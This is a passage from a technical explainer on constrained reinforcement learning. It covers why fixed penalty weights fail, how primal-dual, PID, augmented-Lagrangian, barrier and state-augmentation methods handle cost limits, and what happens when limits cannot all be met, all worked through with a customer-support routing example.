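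Finding the best multiplier, fixing it, and training on the resulting single reward may not solve the constrained problem. In this example the best multiplier is 1, at which moving right earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. Szepesvári calls this approach the "scalarization fallacy" and explains it with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's winnings average zero whatever she does. She should still play at random, because if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper. Similarly, the solution to a constrained problem must remain best when the multiplier can change in response. If the support agent sent everything down the slow path, the multiplier would rise above 2.5 and that policy would no longer be best.

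Szepesvári notes that if an operator chooses at random what each customer sees, it will face questions about accountability, reproducibility and explanation. However, restricting the agent to deterministic policies can lose a lot of reward and makes the problem harder to solve. With a shared discount factor, a linear program can find the best randomised policy, but even checking whether any deterministic policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

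### A third of the time in each region

Some tasks require randomness even from a fixed starting point. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. The agent must move from the base to one of the regions, where it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

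An agent that chooses between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because it spends a third of its time in each place. Apart from a constant, the weighted reward is 1 for a step at the base, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂.

| Weights | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spends half its time at the base, the most possible |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R₁ forever |
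| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R₂ forever |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, because every policy earns the same |

The solution is among the best policies only in the last row, where all policies tie, so the reward can't be used to single it out. The weights λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 do give the correct value for the problem, which is a third of the time at the base. There is no duality gap, so the best multipliers give the maximum reward attainable within the limits, but not a policy that attains it.

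Memory can replace the random choice. An agent that remembers its last few moves could repeat the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ and meet both requirements exactly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a form of memory in their solution. They keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs, so each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind in that multiplier's region.

### When the right answer is not even a tie

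In the three examples so far, at least one weight makes the right policy tie for best. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where no weight does this. The task is to choose the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.866.

Suppose the problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x limited to at most 1/2. The correct answer is π/6. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any weight c ≥ 0, the graph of that function bulges upward over this range, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and none of the allowance is used. At c = 1, both ends are equally low. Setting c to the problem's exact multiplier,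 about 0.577, makes π/6 the highest point of the curve and therefore the worst choice. Ramirez and colleagues recover the correct answer with multipliers that change during training, as long as they damp the updates.

The cosine example matters less for an agent that may randomise. If the agent chooses 0 or π/2 with equal probability, its average sine is 0.5, which meets the limit on average, and its average cosine is also 0.5, which is much better than 0.866. The example therefore matters most when the operator needs a single answer, such as one compressed model that must fit on every device.

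Ramirez and colleagues also identify cases in which a fixed weight works. If the objective and the constraints are convex, the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum with the right multipliers. If the objective is strictly convex, that solution is the only minimiser. The support agent's objective is not strictly convex because its score is a straight line in x, but a router that can distinguish between requests may come closer to meeting the condition. Suppose the slow path's advantage varies evenly across requests from 0 to 40 percentage points, still averaging 20, and the router can measure it for each request. A weight of 3.125 points per dollar then sends a request down the slow path only if its advantage is above 25 points. This sends 37.5% of requests down the slow path, so the agent spends an average of $0.05 per request and resolves about 82% of them without randomising.

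Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that, with n constraints, there is a best policy that randomises in at most n states. A router that distinguishes a thousand kinds of request under a single cost limit therefore needs to randomise for at most one of them, and if each kind is rare, a fixed weight can come very close to the best feasible policy. However, that weight is right only for the traffic it was computed on. If every request's advantage rose by five points, the weight of 3.125 would send half the traffic to the slow path, and the average cost would reach $0.06.

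### Letting the state record what has been spent

The amount a session actually spent is a property of that session's history, unlike an average over possible histories. A fixed scalar reward can therefore express a limit on actual spending if the state available to the router includes a running total. In the earlier example of a four-request session with a $0.20 budget, the best policy within the budget uses the slow path once and resolves an average of 3.0 requests. Using the slow path four times resolves an average of 3.6. A single penalty of more than 0.6 points, applied when the running total passes $0.20, makes overspending score worse than staying within the budget.

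Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a general version. They add the cost so far to the state and, if an episode goes over budget, subtract λ times its entire cost from the reward. If λ is infinite, the policy that maximizes this penalized reward is the best of those that never go over budget. If λ is finite but above a bound they derive, that policy always meets a limit on average cost, but another policy that meets the limit may earn more of the original reward.

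For the support agent, using the slow path for all four requests costs $0.40, so the penalty outweighs the 0.6 points gained once λ is above 1.5 points per dollar. (The theorem's bound of 15 is safe but far higher than necessary here.) Above 1.5, the best policy uses one slow answer per session, spends $0.04 per request and resolves 75%. A limit on average cost alone would allow 77.5%, but no λ produces that result, because below 1.5 the agent uses the slow path every time. In practice, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm also varies λ, cutting it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within budget, down to a floor, so that the agent doesn't become too cautious.

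Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state and replace the task's ordinary cost with a large number n once the budget is gone. They prove that in the limit of infinite n, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost is also optimal among policies that stay within budget with probability one. In a simulated pendulum task, their versions of three standard algorithms stayed within budget in every test run, while the multiplier methods they compared sometimes exceeded it. They tested each policy on only 100 runs, so a policy with a true violation rate of about 3% could still have shown no violations. In a harder navigation task, their versions exceeded the budget in a few runs.

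In another test, Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state in a double-pendulum task, and the agent left much of its budget unused and performed far worse. With the remaining budget in the state, and training budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, a single policy could work with different budgets, so an operator could change the limit without retraining. Setting n to 10,000 or more brought back some violations, which they attribute to numerical problems. They didn't treat several constraints at once, and their method doesn't prevent violations during training, which is a serious gap for an agent that trains on live customers.

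A running total can also enforce a long-run average if it isn't reset after each session. Suppose the support agent tracks how far its total spending is above or below a budget of $0.05 per request, and uses the slow path whenever this balance is zero or below. A slow answer adds five cents to the balance and a fast one subtracts three. Starting from zero, the balance in cents goes 5, 2, −1, 4, 1, −2, 3, 0 and then repeats. The agent gives three slow answers in every eight, or 37.5%, without randomising, and its total overspend never exceeds five cents. If an update raises the slow path's price to $0.12, the same rule cuts the share of slow answers to 30%, as long as the agent calculates the balance from actual bills.

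*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) builds a balance like this into a fixed reward. Its function Φ turns the balance z into a penalty that is zero when there is no overspend, grows with the square of a small overspend, and grows linearly beyond that. Each step earns its ordinary reward plus Φ(z) before the step minus Φ(z) after it. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for the last, so the total is the ordinary reward minus the penalty on the final balance. An agent that overspends and later makes up for it incurs no penalty overall. Because the linear part has a limited slope, no single step can bring an enormous penalty, whereas *Sauté RL* uses an infinite one.

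They prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the total loss of reward after T steps grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. Earlier algorithms that were practical to compute guaranteed only T^(2/3) or worse under comparable assumptions. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound is 1,000 for the new algorithm and at least 10,000 for the earlier ones. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs, fixed dynamics, and some policy that satisfies the limit with a known margin to spare. An update that changes how the agent's tools respond would break the assumption of fixed dynamics. The computation grows as T^2.5, so a run ten times as long takes about 300 times as many operations.

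### Letting the reward change during learning

Another way to express such goals is to keep the original state and let the reward change. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Constrained decision processes, imitating an expert and exploring as evenly as possible are all special cases. The paper proves that for some of these goals, no stationary reward (one that stays the same over time) has exactly the right set of best policies. Every stationary reward has a deterministic best policy, but some goals have no deterministic best policy, which is also why fixed weights fail in the support example.

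The method is a repeated game. In each round, one player sets a reward based on the policies so far, and the other uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for that reward. If both players learn well enough, the average of the policies approaches a solution, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds. Reward is "enough" in the sense that any algorithm that solves the standard reinforcement learning problem can serve as the second player.

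The guarantee covers the average, but the latest policy may be far from it. For the support agent, the weight would move back and forth around 2.5 points per dollar, and the policy would switch between all-slow and all-fast. If three rounds in eight were all-slow, the average would be the right mix, but the agent would spend $0.10 per request while using an all-slow policy. An operator could instead keep the old policies and choose one at random for each request. That is easy with two routing rules but difficult with thousands of versions of a large network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their policies.

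### What the counterexamples rule out

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting when the problem has such constraints. That is correct if the reward has to be a fixed function of the original states and actions. No such reward, including a weighted sum of the costs, can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. A weighted sum can also miss the best single answer when the trade-off has the shape of the cosine example. The conclusion doesn't extend to a reward that depends on the costs incurred so far or one that changes during learning.

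The method an operator needs depends on the type of limit. For a limit on each session's total, a fixed penalty works if the agent can see how much it has already used. For a limit on a long-run average, either the agent has to track how far it is over or under the limit from one request to the next, or something outside the agent has to keep adjusting the penalty.

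## Multipliers that adjust during training

In a primal-dual method, the training program adjusts the penalty weights itself. It improves the policy on a weighted reward, measures how far the policy is over or under each limit, and raises or lowers that limit's weight accordingly. Stooke and colleagues call this perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning.

### The Lagrangian and the two updates

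Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and Cᵢ(π) its expected total of cost i, which may be at most dᵢ. The Lagrangian attaches a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the m constraints:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(Cₘ(π) − dₘ).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy, then picks the multipliers to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising that limit's multiplier. If the policy meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which makes L equal to R(π). The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

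A primal-dual method approximates the contest by alternating two updates. The first improves the policy at the current multipliers, using r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₘcₘ as the reward. The second changes each multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)).

The multiplier grows by the step size η times the violation, and shrinks by η times the slack when the agent is under the limit. It never falls below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for increasing the quantity being limited. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

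With only the cost limit in force, the support agent's Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = 0.70 + 0.20x − λ(0.08x − 0.03).

Suppose the router switches at once to the best policy for the current multiplier, takes the slow path when the two tie, and has a step size of 1. An all-slow policy is $0.05 over the limit and raises the multiplier by 0.05. An all-fast policy is $0.03 under and lowers it by 0.03. Starting from 2.50, the multiplier goes 2.55, 2.52, 2.49, 2.54, 2.51, 2.48, 2.53, 2.50, then repeats. All traffic takes the slow path in three of every eight updates, so the average share of slow requests is 37.5% and the mean cost is $0.05. The running balance in the previous section produced the same cycle, because a multiplier is a running balance of past violations times the step size.

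Training usually starts with the multipliers at zero. The support agent would then send every request down the slow path for about 50 updates, until the multiplier reached 2.5. At 1,000 requests per update, it would overspend by about $2,500 and never recover that money, because the multiplier stays near 2.5 from then on. A step size of 10 cuts the initial overspending to about $250 but makes the multiplier swing between 2.3 and 3.0.

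Adding up the updates also shows why the method meets its limits in the long run. The floor at zero can only raise a multiplier, so if the multiplier starts at zero, the net violation over K updates is at most λ/η, where λ is the multiplier's latest value. The average violation is therefore at most λ/(ηK), which shrinks towards zero as K grows, as long as the multiplier stays bounded.

With several limits, each multiplier needs a step size suited to its units. Suppose the operator also uses a step size of 1 for latency, measured in seconds. One all-slow update is 10 seconds over the limit, so the latency multiplier rises to 10 points per second and all traffic moves to the fast path. The next two updates are all fast and each 7 seconds under the limit, which lowers the multiplier to 3 and then to zero. Because the multiplier can't go below zero, 4 of the last 7 seconds have no effect. The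 agent ends up all slow in one update out of three and resolves 76.7% of requests instead of 77.5%. A much smaller step size keeps the latency multiplier close to zero, which is right for a limit that isn't binding.

### Zero duality gap and its conditions

For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because the best feasible policy breaks no limit and so the multipliers don't reduce its reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). For the support agent, D(λ) is 0.90 − 0.05λ for λ up to 2.5 and 0.70 + 0.03λ above that. Its minimum, at λ = 2.5, is 0.775, the same as the best feasible success rate of 77.5%. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, which is zero here.

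Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that constrained decision processes in general have no duality gap, even though the reward is not a concave function of the policy. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). If one policy is best for one set of limits and another is best for a second set, there is a third policy whose frequencies of states and actions lie halfway between theirs. Its reward and costs also lie halfway between theirs, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. Under the assumptions above, this is enough to make the duality gap zero.

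The policy with room to spare also bounds the best multiplier, which can be at most the reward that policy gives up divided by its slack. The all-fast policy gives up 0.075 successes per request and has $0.03 of slack, so the multiplier is at most 2.5. If no policy can meet the limits, the multiplier grows without end.

The duality gap can be above zero when a policy must meet its limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap in that example disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. An operator who asks an agent to stay within budget under any plausible change in its tools therefore can't rely on the theorem that the gap is zero.

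A neural network also can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by ε, the largest difference, summed over actions, between the action probabilities a policy calls for in some state and those of the network's closest match. They show that solving the dual problem then loses at most

(B₀ + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the main reward per step, B bounds the constrained quantities, and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers for slightly tighter limits. With both bounds at 1, Λ at 2.5, ε at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 3.5, out of a maximum total reward of 100. If no policy can meet the tighter limits, Λ is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

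They demonstrate the effect on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal over one of two bridges and must avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap widened as they forced larger groups of neighbouring squares to share one action rule, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They also concede that the theorem doesn't cover most policy networks in the literature, which output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, if a support router has to treat every request alike and can't randomise, its only feasible policy is all-fast, which resolves 70%. The dual value is still 77.5%, which leaves a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

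### An average that complies and a version that doesn't

A zero gap does not guarantee that multiplier training converges to the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) infer that it does in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, but the support agent is a counterexample because it never stops switching between two policies. Paternain and colleagues prove that D(λ) converges under their algorithm. If the multiplier starts at zero, getting D(λ) within a chosen accuracy e takes at most λ²/(2ηe) updates, apart from fixed errors due to the step size and imperfect policy updates. For the support agent, an accuracy of one percentage point takes at most 313 updates. At update 313, the estimated value of the problem is close to 77.5%, but the policy may still be spending $0.10 per request.

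As with the repeated game in the previous section, the guarantee covers only the average over training, but a company usually releases the last version. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) make this point about language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. An operator who stopped the support agent's training at a random point in its cycle would have a three-in-eight chance of releasing the all-slow version.

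The average also lets later slack cancel earlier violations. Over the eight-update cycle, three updates are $0.05 over the limit and five are $0.03 under it, so the net violation is zero. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the amounts by which a policy exceeds its limit, so slack does not offset violations. By that measure, the support agent's total violation keeps growing by $0.15 per cycle. The net figure is reasonable for a monthly budget, where money saved in one week can pay for another, but it is a poor measure of harm, because a week with fewer harmful actions than the limit allows does nothing for the customers harmed the week before.

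As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the floor at zero caps the credit an agent can build up, but the cap can be high. Suppose the slow path is out of service and all requests take the fast path. With a step size of 1, the multiplier falls from 2.5 to zero in 84 updates. When the slow path returns, the agent uses it for every request for about 50 updates, at twice the limit, although the long-run average stays within the limit. An operator could prevent this by pausing the multiplier during the outage or by setting a floor above zero, though the higher floor loses some reward if the best multiplier later falls below it.

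### Keeping the multipliers running in service

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that no single policy in the sequence need be right, so they deploy the whole procedure that produces the sequence. Their policy takes both the state and the current multipliers as input. During training, the program draws states and multipliers at random, without an update rule for the multipliers, and uses any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn the best behaviour for each combination. After deployment, the network stays fixed and the multipliers start at zero. Every T₀ steps, the system compares the costs incurred over those steps with the limits and updates the multipliers by the usual rule.

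Their Theorem 1 rests on three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every limit by a fixed margin.
- The amount by which any single step can be over or under a limit is at most some number B.
- The average cost measured over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average for the policy then in use. An appendix replaces this assumption with a suitable choice of T₀.

If the agent always acts on the best policy for the current multipliers, its long-run average costs meet every limit with probability one, and its long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. For the support agent, B is $0.05, so a step size of 1 lowers the success rate by at most 0.125 percentage points, and a step size of 10 by at most 1.25. The guarantee covers the actual sequence of requests, which is stronger than a guarantee about expected cost. However, it does not cover any particular week, and it holds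 only while the multipliers keep updating. If the operator freezes the multiplier at 2.49, the agent chooses the slow option for every request from then on.

An ordinary primal-dual method kept running after deployment would also satisfy the constraints on average, but it reacts more slowly because it has to retrain the policy whenever a multiplier changes. In the task of monitoring two regions, a multiplier passed its switching point at about training run 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about run 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger. Girstl and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that learn one value estimate for the combined reward, where a large change in the multiplier makes the entire estimate outdated. Their method learns reward and cost estimates that share one model of where actions lead, and applies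 the multiplier only when the agent chooses an action.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested their method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The test was fairly easy, because the requirements took up only half the agent's time and there was no other reward to maximise, so it doesn't show how much reward the method gives up to meet requirements.

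The limit appears only in the multiplier update, so an operator could cut the deployed support agent's budget from $0.05 to $0.04 without retraining, and the share of slow answers would fall to 25%. The assumption about measurement is harder to meet. Token bills arrive quickly, but a wrongly refused refund may not be discovered until weeks later, after the multiplier has been updated using a harm rate that was too low. Retraining the network in service adds another risk, because the theorem requires the new version to behave well at every multiplier the system might reach, and recent traffic covers only a narrow range of them.

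### Why multipliers swing

So far the support router has jumped straight to the best policy. Real training changes a policy gradually, and this creates a second kind of oscillation. Suppose the slow share x moves at a rate equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, 0.20 − 0.08λ, while λ moves at the rate η(0.08x − 0.03). Combining the two gives the acceleration of x:

x″ = −0.0064η(x − 0.375).

This equation also describes a weight on a spring without friction, so the share swings around 37.5% forever. Li and colleagues show that when both sides of such a problem update simultaneously in separate steps, each update takes them further from the solution. With both step sizes at 1, the support agent's distance from the solution grows by 0.3% per update and doubles about every 217 updates, until x reaches 0 or 1.

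Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control engineering, in which a controller adjusts an input, such as a heater's power, to hold a measurement at a target. The usual multiplier update is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is over its limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, just as the cost comes back down to the limit. Curvature in the reward and the costs damps the swings, but the support agent's reward and costs are straight lines, so its swings have no damping.

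Convergence proofs for earlier methods rely on updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy to handle the interaction between them. Stooke and colleagues observe that many versions of the policy may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping the swings with PID control

Their remedy is to set the multiplier from three terms, as a standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller does. At each update the program takes these steps:

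1. It computes the current violation Δ, the measured cost minus the limit.
2. It adds Δ to a running total I, which cannot fall below zero.
3. It computes the rise ∂ in cost since the last update, counting a fall as zero.
4. It sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to a violation immediately and disappears as soon as the violation ends. In the support example, it adds −0.0064 K_P x′ to the equation above, which acts as friction, so x settles at 37.5% and λ at 2.5. The damped multiplier holds the agent at that mix by rising whenever x drifts above 37.5% and falling whenever it drifts below. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

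Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Raising its step size to 0.1 removed the oscillation but made the penalty swing between its extremes and lowered the final reward. Adding the proportional term kept rewards high and reduced total violations in all four environments they studied closely, for every integral setting below about 0.1.

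Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier on their tasks, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID control lowered the mean cost during training from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

The proportional term is closely related to the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation, (c/2)(C − d)², to the usual multiplier term. The slope of that penalty is c(C − d) times the slope of the cost, so training behaves as if the multiplier were λ + c(C − d), which is the integral term plus a proportional one. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2026), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two methods are equivalent, so the older method's guarantees carry over. With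 enough damping, according to Ramirez and colleagues, training can converge locally to any well-behaved constrained solution, including those that no fixed penalty reaches.

The equivalence holds only if the model takes a single gradient step for each multiplier update. With several steps, the squared penalty weakens as the violation shrinks, while the PID multiplier stays fixed until the next update. Many reinforcement learning programs take several steps on each batch of experience, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for these programs.

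### Corrections that depend on the slope of the constraint

A violation of a given size may need a large change to the policy or a small one, depending on how steeply cost responds to the model's parameters. *CSPO* builds this into the update. If g is the violation and ‖∇g‖ the steepness of the cost, the shortest step back to the limit has length of roughly g/‖∇g‖. The method aims to cover a fraction α of that distance by using the effective multiplier

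λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖².

When the support agent is all slow (x = 1), the violation is $0.05 and the slope is 0.08, so x must fall by 0.625 to meet the limit. The correction alone would move x to about 0.81 with α at 0.3, and to about 0.47 with α at 0.85. The extra term becomes zero once the policy meets the limit, so the method has the same candidate solutions as the original problem.

The developers compared it with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Each cell in the table below shows the final reward followed by the final cost.

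| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134; 24.3 | 3,190; 25.3 | 3,232; 24.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841; 24.6 | 2,798; 24.2 | 2,008; 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607; 22.6 | 1,579; 21.4 | 1,692; 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7; 26.8 | 6.2; 24.6 | 27.1; 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8; 22.0 | 6.4; 25.1 | 23.8; 23.7 |

*CSPO* kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, while the ordinary and PID multipliers each exceeded the limit on four, sometimes by very little. PID control did well on walking and running tasks but badly on navigation, where its rewards were less than a third of the ordinary multiplier's. Each result averages only five training runs, and the HalfCheetah results vary too much for *CSPO*'s lead over the ordinary multiplier there to mean much.

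The method still violates the limit during training. On HalfCheetah, it took an average of 4.2 training rounds to return to the limit when cost responded weakly to the parameters, and 7.5 when cost responded strongly, because it is designed to take smaller steps in the second case. It also needs a good estimate of the slope, which is hard to get when costs are sparse, according to the paper. In the support example, a batch of 1,000 requests contains between one and three harmful actions on average, too few to show reliably which way to change the policy.

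### Penalties that start before the limit

Except for the derivative term in PID control, these updates respond mainly to violations that have already happened. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, which is a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. If s is the remaining slack, the penalty is −(1/τ) log s, where τ sets how sharply it rises. Very close to the limit and beyond it, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope τ, which keeps it finite.

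The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(τs), which rises as the slack s shrinks. With τ at 100, the support agent's reward and penalty balance when the slack is $0.004. The agent then spends $0.046 per request, sends 32.5% of requests down the slow path and resolves 76.5%. It settles on a single mix below the limit and gives up one percentage point of success. That loss matches the general bound of m/τ that Yang and colleagues derive for m constraints. They also reward the agent for exploring near the limit, which adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink as τ grows.

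Yang and colleagues report a mean cost under the limit on all four simulated running tasks, with little variation between training runs. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, their method averaged a cost of 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for an ordinary multiplier. It also earned a higher reward, 3,747 compared with 3,303. A barrier alone doesn't explain the result, because an older barrier method they also tested exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. They also state that multiplier methods' total violations exceed their own method's by an amount that grows without bound as training goes on. That can't be true of every multiplier method, since one that settles within the limit accumulates only a finite total of violations.

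The margin below the limit is itself useful for a deployed agent. At $0.046 per request, the support agent would stay within its limit even if the slow path's price rose from $0.10 to about $0.112 and nobody updated the policy.

### Optimistic updates and the final version

Li and colleagues target the final version directly with an optimistic method, which updates each side using a prediction of the other's next update. With the simple prediction used in their experiments, the multiplier moves by 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the latest signal from the constraint and gₜ₋₁ is the one before. Over time, these moves add up to the running total of the signals plus one extra copy of the latest, so the method again adds a proportional term to an integral one.

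They prove that the policy and the multipliers both converge to the solution, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every allowed response some probability. It also relies on a penalty used in language-model training, with weight β, for moving away from that reference model. Suppose the support router's reference is an even split between the two paths, and β is 0.05. The best share of slow answers then falls smoothly as the multiplier rises, from 50% at 2.5 to 37.5% at about 2.82. With the penalty, one multiplier gives the right mix, so training has a single policy to converge to.

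If the model has a limited set of parameters and the estimates are noisy, the theorem guarantees only convergence near the solution, at a distance that depends on the resulting errors. The final version may therefore be slightly over its limit. The theorem also assumes that rewards, costs and requests stay fixed. If a tool update raises the slow path's price, the solution moves, and the released version stays at the old solution until training catches up.

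Li and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, training it to be helpful subject to a limit on harmfulness. They chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. The method therefore works better than the ordinary one at large step sizes, but a well-tuned ordinary multiplier might have done as well. Learned models also produced the helpfulness and safety scores, so the final version met a limit on predicted harm.

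## Limits that cannot all be met

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) gives a guarantee for many coupled limits. Like other guarantees for multiplier methods, it assumes that a single policy can meet all the limits with room to spare. An operator can break this assumption by adding one more reasonable limit.

Suppose the company behind the support agent also promises to resolve 80% of requests. To do that, the agent must send at least half its traffic down the slow path. The cost limit allows at most 37.5%, and the latency limit at most 41.2%. The harm limit allows at most 50%, which leaves no margin. The agent can meet any one of these three limits or the promise alone, but no split of traffic meets all four.

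Whether all the limits can be met depends on which policies are available. The router described earlier, which could measure how much each request would gain from the slow path, resolved about 82% of requests at $0.05 each and would meet all four limits. An operator should therefore look for a better policy before relaxing any limit.

The plain router chooses only one number, so if its limits can't all be met, two of them must be incompatible. With more choices, three limits can conflict even if any two are compatible. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to send maths problems to three language models, which may receive at most 25%, 50% and 100% of the calls. If the last limit were 20%, the controller could meet any two of the limits by sending the other calls to the third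 model. It couldn't meet all three, because together they would allow only 95% of the calls.

### Multipliers without a feasible policy

This example uses only the success floor, with multiplier μ, and the cost limit, with multiplier λ, and success counts only through its floor. The agent prefers the slow path when 0.20μ exceeds 0.08λ. With step sizes of 1, an all-slow update lowers μ by 0.10 and raises λ by 0.05, while an all-fast update raises μ by 0.10 and lowers λ by 0.03. No mix of these updates keeps both multipliers steady. In the long run, 48.3% of updates are all slow, and μ and λ rise without end, by about 0.003 and 0.009 per update. On average, the agent resolves 79.7% of requests and spends $0.059 per request, which breaks both limits.

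That share minimises the sum of the squared violations, with success as a fraction and cost in dollars. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) cites a similar result for convex problems, where the augmented Lagrangian converges to the solution for the closest set of limits that some policy can meet. But which set is closest depends on the units. If the operator measures cost in cents and keeps both step sizes at 1, the long-run slow share drops to about 37.5%, and almost all of the violation falls on the success floor.

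A multiplier that keeps growing also makes the main reward, whose weight stays at 1, matter less and less. In the experiments in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian and colleagues, 2020), reward collapsed under an ordinary multiplier when no policy could meet the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that its limit may be impossible to meet. For the support agent without the success floor, the best cost multiplier is 2.5, so a value of 10 that was still rising would be a clear warning.

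### What a cap on the multiplier does

Many training programs stop this growth with a cap. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) keeps each multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum during training. It also tests different multiplier values after training, in a simulation where a team of agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Values between 0.05 and 1 gave a useful range of trade-offs. At 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions, and these movements could cause new collisions.

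*Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) lets the model break each limit by an amount called slack, and adds a penalty of β per unit of slack. The multiplier on each limit then can't exceed β. Capping a multiplier therefore changes the problem, because it is equivalent to replacing the limit with a soft one that the agent may break for a fixed penalty per unit.

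Suppose an engineer caps both of the support agent's multipliers at 5 to keep training stable. The cost multiplier reaches 5 after about 580 updates, when the floor's multiplier is only about 2. The floor's multiplier can still rise, so the agent settles at giving slow answers to half the requests and spends $0.06 per request. If the engineer had capped the floor's multiplier at 1, the agent would have stayed at $0.05 and missed the floor. The caps therefore determine which limit the agent breaks. A cap that is too low can also make the agent break a limit it could have met. Without the success floor, for instance, capping the cost multiplier at 2, below the 2.5 it needs, would make the agent use the slow path for every request.

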